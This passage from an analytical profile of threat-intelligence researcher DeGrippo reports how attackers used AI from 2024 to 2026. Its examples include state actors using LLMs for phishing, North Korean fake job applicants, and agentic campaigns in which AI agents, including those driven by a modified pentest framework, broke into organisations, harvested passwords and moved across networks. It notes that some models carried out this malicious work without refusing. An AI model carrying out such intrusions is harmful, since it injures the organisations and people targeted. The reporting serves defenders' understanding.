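Starting from known attacks can miss a new kind of attack, which won't appear in anyone's data until someone notices it. A long list of precautions might have covered it by luck, though few teams have time to work through it all. The lessons also come largely from Microsoft, which can afford teams of specialists that a small software firm cannot. The book addresses this in a chapter called "Crawl, Walk, Run", which starts with working out what the company values, who is responsible for its critical systems and what an attacker would want.

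## Attackers' use of AI and the move to Palo Alto Networks, 2024 to 2026

### State-backed actors try language models

In February 2024, while DeGrippo was at Microsoft, the company and OpenAI published research on how state-backed actors were using large language models (LLMs). LLMs are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, translate, summarise and program. Microsoft already knew some of the infrastructure these groups used and shared the details so that OpenAI could look for the groups on its own platform.

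Microsoft described five groups. Forest Blizzard, part of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, which may have related to the war in Ukraine. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked up think tanks and experts on the country and drafted text probably meant for phishing them. An Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, generated phishing emails, including one made to look like it came from an international development agency and another meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Crimson Sandstorm overlaps with Tortoiseshell, which Proofpoint calls TA456 and which had invented the aerobics instructor Marcella Flores.

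The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon used the models for translation and for writing small programs. Salmon Typhoon used them much like a search engine, to look up intelligence agencies and well-known people. The model refused the group's request for code that looked malicious.

The two companies found no significant attacks that used the models, and no especially new techniques. They disabled the accounts. The finding covers only models they could monitor and groups Microsoft already knew about, so the companies would have missed an attacker using another company's model.

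In her interview with IT Brew a month later, DeGrippo treated AI mainly as a tool for defenders. She said analysts curated the intelligence behind Copilot for Security by hand, and that it had to be "rigorously verified". Another team tried to break the model. When asked about trends, she talked about SIM swapping and didn't mention attackers' use of AI. One short interview is weak evidence of what she thought, but her answer fits what Microsoft had just found.

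### North Korea's invented job applicants

Two years later, on 6 March 2026, Microsoft published a second study, which described AI as "tradecraft", by then an ordinary part of how attackers work. Its main examples were two North Korean groups, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet.

Jasper Sleet is Microsoft's name for North Koreans who get remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They used LLMs to pick out the skills listed in job adverts and write a CV and cover letter to match. They also used AI to choose names and email addresses to suit the applicant's supposed background. The workers put their faces into stolen identity documents with image software, and sometimes used the same AI-made portrait on several applications with slight changes. In interviews, they hid their accents with voice-changing software. Once hired, they used AI to reply to colleagues and write code in fields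 they did not know well.

Coral Sleet used AI to build fake company websites and to write and revise malware. Microsoft said people still set the objectives, chose the targets and decided when to deploy an attack. It had seen early experiments with agentic AI, in which a model plans and carries out steps itself, but no large-scale use, mostly because the systems were still unreliable.

DeGrippo interviewed two of the analysts five days later in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026). Greg Schlomer said Jasper Sleet had thousands of operators, in cells that each chose their own tools. That gave them more freedom to try AI than North Korea's more bureaucratic intelligence groups had. The work of creating believable fake identities used to limit how many jobs the workers could apply for, and AI removed that limit. The transcript attributes this last point to DeGrippo,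 but it reads like Schlomer's answer to her question. Much of the workers' AI use was also hard to distinguish from an honest applicant's use of AI for help with a cover letter.

DeGrippo said the North Koreans' habit of doing whatever works was closer to the attitude of criminals than to that of other state-backed actors, so it made sense to her that they had taken up AI early. She had always found criminals interesting for the same freedom to improvise.

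She also asked whether attackers were using malware written entirely by AI. The other analyst, introduced only as Vlad H, said "One hundred percent". When DeGrippo asked, he confirmed that he meant real attacks and not research. According to the written study, which was more careful, operators still drove the process from end to end. Both can be true if a model writes every line while a person decides what to build, but the spoken answer makes the attackers sound more automated.

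Vlad H expected AI to make groups harder to identify. He recalled a colleague who could name a program's author from the way one part of the code was arranged. If a model writes the code, a small change to its instructions can completely alter that style. DeGrippo called this "an anonymizing function for code".

### Advice to defenders in spring 2026

DeGrippo was more guarded about the future on the FBI podcast that spring. She said the AI era was "so full of speculation" and that she sometimes worried people were getting ahead of themselves. But she could vouch that attackers used AI to write code and to work faster and on a larger scale, and she liked to say that the "A" in AI should stand for "Accelerated".

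In the same answer, she speculated that attackers could have an AI agent watch for newly published software flaws and try to turn each one into an attack. She thought some had probably started doing this, but she did not present it as something Microsoft had seen.

She also thought AI had given old data thefts new value. Someone who stole 20 terabytes of email and client files from a communications company would once have struggled to search them. An LLM can find every conversation in which people discuss a merger, even when they don't use the term, which an ordinary word search does poorly. A company that judged a past theft harmless because nobody could read that much material may need to think again. Microsoft's March study supports the general point, since it lists summarising stolen data among the common uses of AI.

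She advised companies to keep an "artificial intelligence bill of materials", a list of every AI model, agent and supplier they use. If one of these has a security problem, the company can quickly find out whether it is affected. She gave the example of an attacker taking over a harmless agent and using it for other purposes. She wants staff to decide beforehand how they would remove such an agent, just as she wants executives to decide whether they would pay a ransom before they face one.

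She argued that defenders had to "fight fire with fire". They could make fun of the hype, she said, but AI was here and it did things. One of her examples was ranking a huge spreadsheet of software flaws by urgency. This is a sensible place to start, because a person can check the ranking before acting on it. Microsoft sells AI tools for this kind of work.

Leatherman had heard from the security chief of Amazon Web Services that attackers using AI moved on when they encountered organisations with basic security measures in place.

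### The move to Unit 42

DeGrippo was partner and general manager for global threat intelligence at Microsoft when she left in mid-2026. Joseph quoted her as saying of the new job, "My calling hasn't changed," and she described that calling as understanding how threat actors operate. At Unit 42 she is in charge of reports and services that customers pay for, whereas at Microsoft she had put analysts' findings to use.

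Palo Alto Networks launched two new threat intelligence offerings on 3 August, described in *Introducing Unit 42 Threat Intelligence* (2026). Cortex XTI adds Unit 42's research to the software a customer's security team already uses and matches it to the customer's own systems. Unit 42 Threat Intel Services gives customers access to Unit 42's analysts.

The announcement opens with the claim that security teams "do not need another threat feed". DeGrippo made much the same complaint in 2023, though her name doesn't appear in the announcement. Cortex XTI could pass her same-day test for buyers, because the information arrives in the tools that block threats. Whether access to analysts passes depends more on the customer, since a company without the staff to act on what the analysts say would be buying what she once called gossip.

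Palo Alto Networks says it draws on more than 70,000 customers and identifies nearly nine million new threats a day, but it does not say what counts as one threat. If it counts every altered copy of a malicious file, the number is a poor measure of how many attackers there are or how inventive they have become.

### The August 2026 briefing

On 26 August DeGrippo and Sam Rubin, the senior vice president who runs Unit 42, briefed reporters in New York. Palo Alto Networks had spent months testing the most advanced AI models in two restricted programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries* (2026), the company's testers found as many software flaws as they would normally find in a year. Rubin called the change generational.

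DeGrippo said attackers were already using AI at every stage of an attack, including writing malware, deceiving people and negotiating ransoms. "We are not far from fully agentic attacks across all at once," she said, "but right now it's piece by piece by piece." In *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power from defenders to attackers*, Kapko (2026) also reported four changes she saw: AI was multiplying attackers' efforts, stolen or misused accounts had become the main way in, attackers were getting into widely shared software components, and state-backed actors were learning more about where companies are weak. She had already warned on the FBI podcast about shared software.

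She also said that a lone attacker with such AI, even without long training or experience, could do what had previously taken a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

At the briefing, Rubin described an attacker who had used AI agents against 50 applications and other weaknesses at one customer in less than ten hours. He estimated that this would once have taken at least ten days, according to Kapko, or two weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A week later, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described what appears to be the same case.

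Unit 42 had published a less alarming finding the day before the briefing. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) reported that existing products stop malware written by AI before it runs, because they look at how a program behaves. Yet Rubin told reporters that companies' defences were not necessarily built for attacks at machine speed. Both could be right, because blocking a malicious file is a different problem from keeping up with an intruder who is already inside and using ordinary tools.

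Automated attacks could also fail most of the time. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes a campaign that summer in which an attacker used AI agents and manual work against more than 460 targets. Unit 42 could confirm only three successful break-ins, although there may have been others it couldn't see.

### Testing the forecast

Unit 42 published two accounts of agentic attacks in November, neither signed by DeGrippo. The first, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), concerned Cairn, free software designed to test a network's defences by attacking it. Chinese-speaking attackers used a modified version in August and September for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. They broke into or took data from ten of those organisations.

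Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, explained that the attackers often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. The AI model then repeatedly reviewed the information it had, chose an action, carried it out and recorded the result, until it determined that it had succeeded or it ran out of options. Some operations took 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours. The attackers used Chinese models from Zhipu and DeepSeek. Neither refused the work, unlike the model in Salmon Typhoon's case in 2024, which did refuse.

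The attackers gained access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union, though Unit 42 could not show that they copied them all. They overwrote a live ballot document at an industry standards body. People still chose the targets and could step in at any time, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). In at least one case, they had gathered shared passwords beforehand. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the intrusions were intelligence gathering connected to China, but had not confirmed that the Chinese government was involved.

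The second account, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), covered more than ten campaigns between July and September. People did more in these campaigns, breaking into a web server and leaving a web shell, a hidden program for running commands on it, before handing over to an agent. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the agents then explored the network, collected passwords and moved to other machines, while people made the strategic decisions. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds with a person at the keyboard and 1.4 seconds with an agent. The whole attack may not be 17 times faster, though, because an agent may waste many of its commands. The agents did recover from failure, and one tried five ways of gaining greater control over a machine, one after another.

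DeGrippo's forecast holds up well and was, if anything, late, since some of these attacks were already under way when she said AI was in use only piece by piece. By July, agents were joining several stages together, and a person using Cairn might supply only a target and a goal. Neither account shows a "fully agentic" attack if the term means that an AI system also picks the victim and decides the attack's purpose. A few dozen operations also don't establish what share of all attacks works this way.

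The evidence for her remark about lone attackers is mixed. Unit 42 thought one person or a small team had run all the Cairn operations and had tried to break into 19 organisations within two weeks, a very wide reach for so few people. But the methods were ordinary: weak passwords, badly protected cloud services and flaws that were already public. Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume of attacks but not their complexity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly described such attacks that month as faster and cheaper but not novel. Both assessments are closer to her "Accelerated" than to the idea of one person with the skills of a government agency.

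They also support her older advice about getting the basics right, though a good defence may have to withstand repeated attempts when each one costs so little. The attackers Amazon saw had moved on from well-defended organisations, but the Cairn attackers appear to have gone back to targets that resisted a cheaper model and tried again with a stronger one.

DeGrippo's exchange with Vlad H about anonymous code was partly right. The agents in Dekel and Fakterman's campaigns left tidy section headings in their commands, and often notes explaining their reasoning. Defenders can use these to recognise that an AI system is at work, but can't easily use them to identify the group behind it, because the agents write new code each time.

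### Selling protection and warning of danger

Palo Alto Networks gains when its customers worry about AI. When it introduced a service called Frontier AI Defense in May 2026, its *A New Era of Security* (2026) warned that companies had less time to prepare than most leaders realised. The threat intelligence products followed in August, about three weeks before the briefing. The company lists 15 related products and services above the text of Dekel and Fakterman's research. DeGrippo is responsible for some of what it sells, so she has a more direct interest in customers' alarm about AI than she had at Microsoft.

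She has often said things that don't help sales, such as the burglar analogy and her rule about asking where data comes from, and she warned about speculation only months before the briefing. But she said all of this before she joined Palo Alto Networks, and she has sounded more alarmed in public since. The models also improved a great deal in those months, so her change of tone could reflect the evidence, the new job or both.

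The November research supports much of what she said in August, but it comes from the same company and relies on data that outsiders cannot fully check. The British agency has no security products to sell, which makes its view useful. It agrees with her about speed but gives less support to the idea that attackers have gained new abilities. After the Cairn attacks, Unit 42 itself recommended better control of accounts and passwords, fewer systems exposed to the internet, and prompt repair of known flaws, much of which a company can do without buying anything new.
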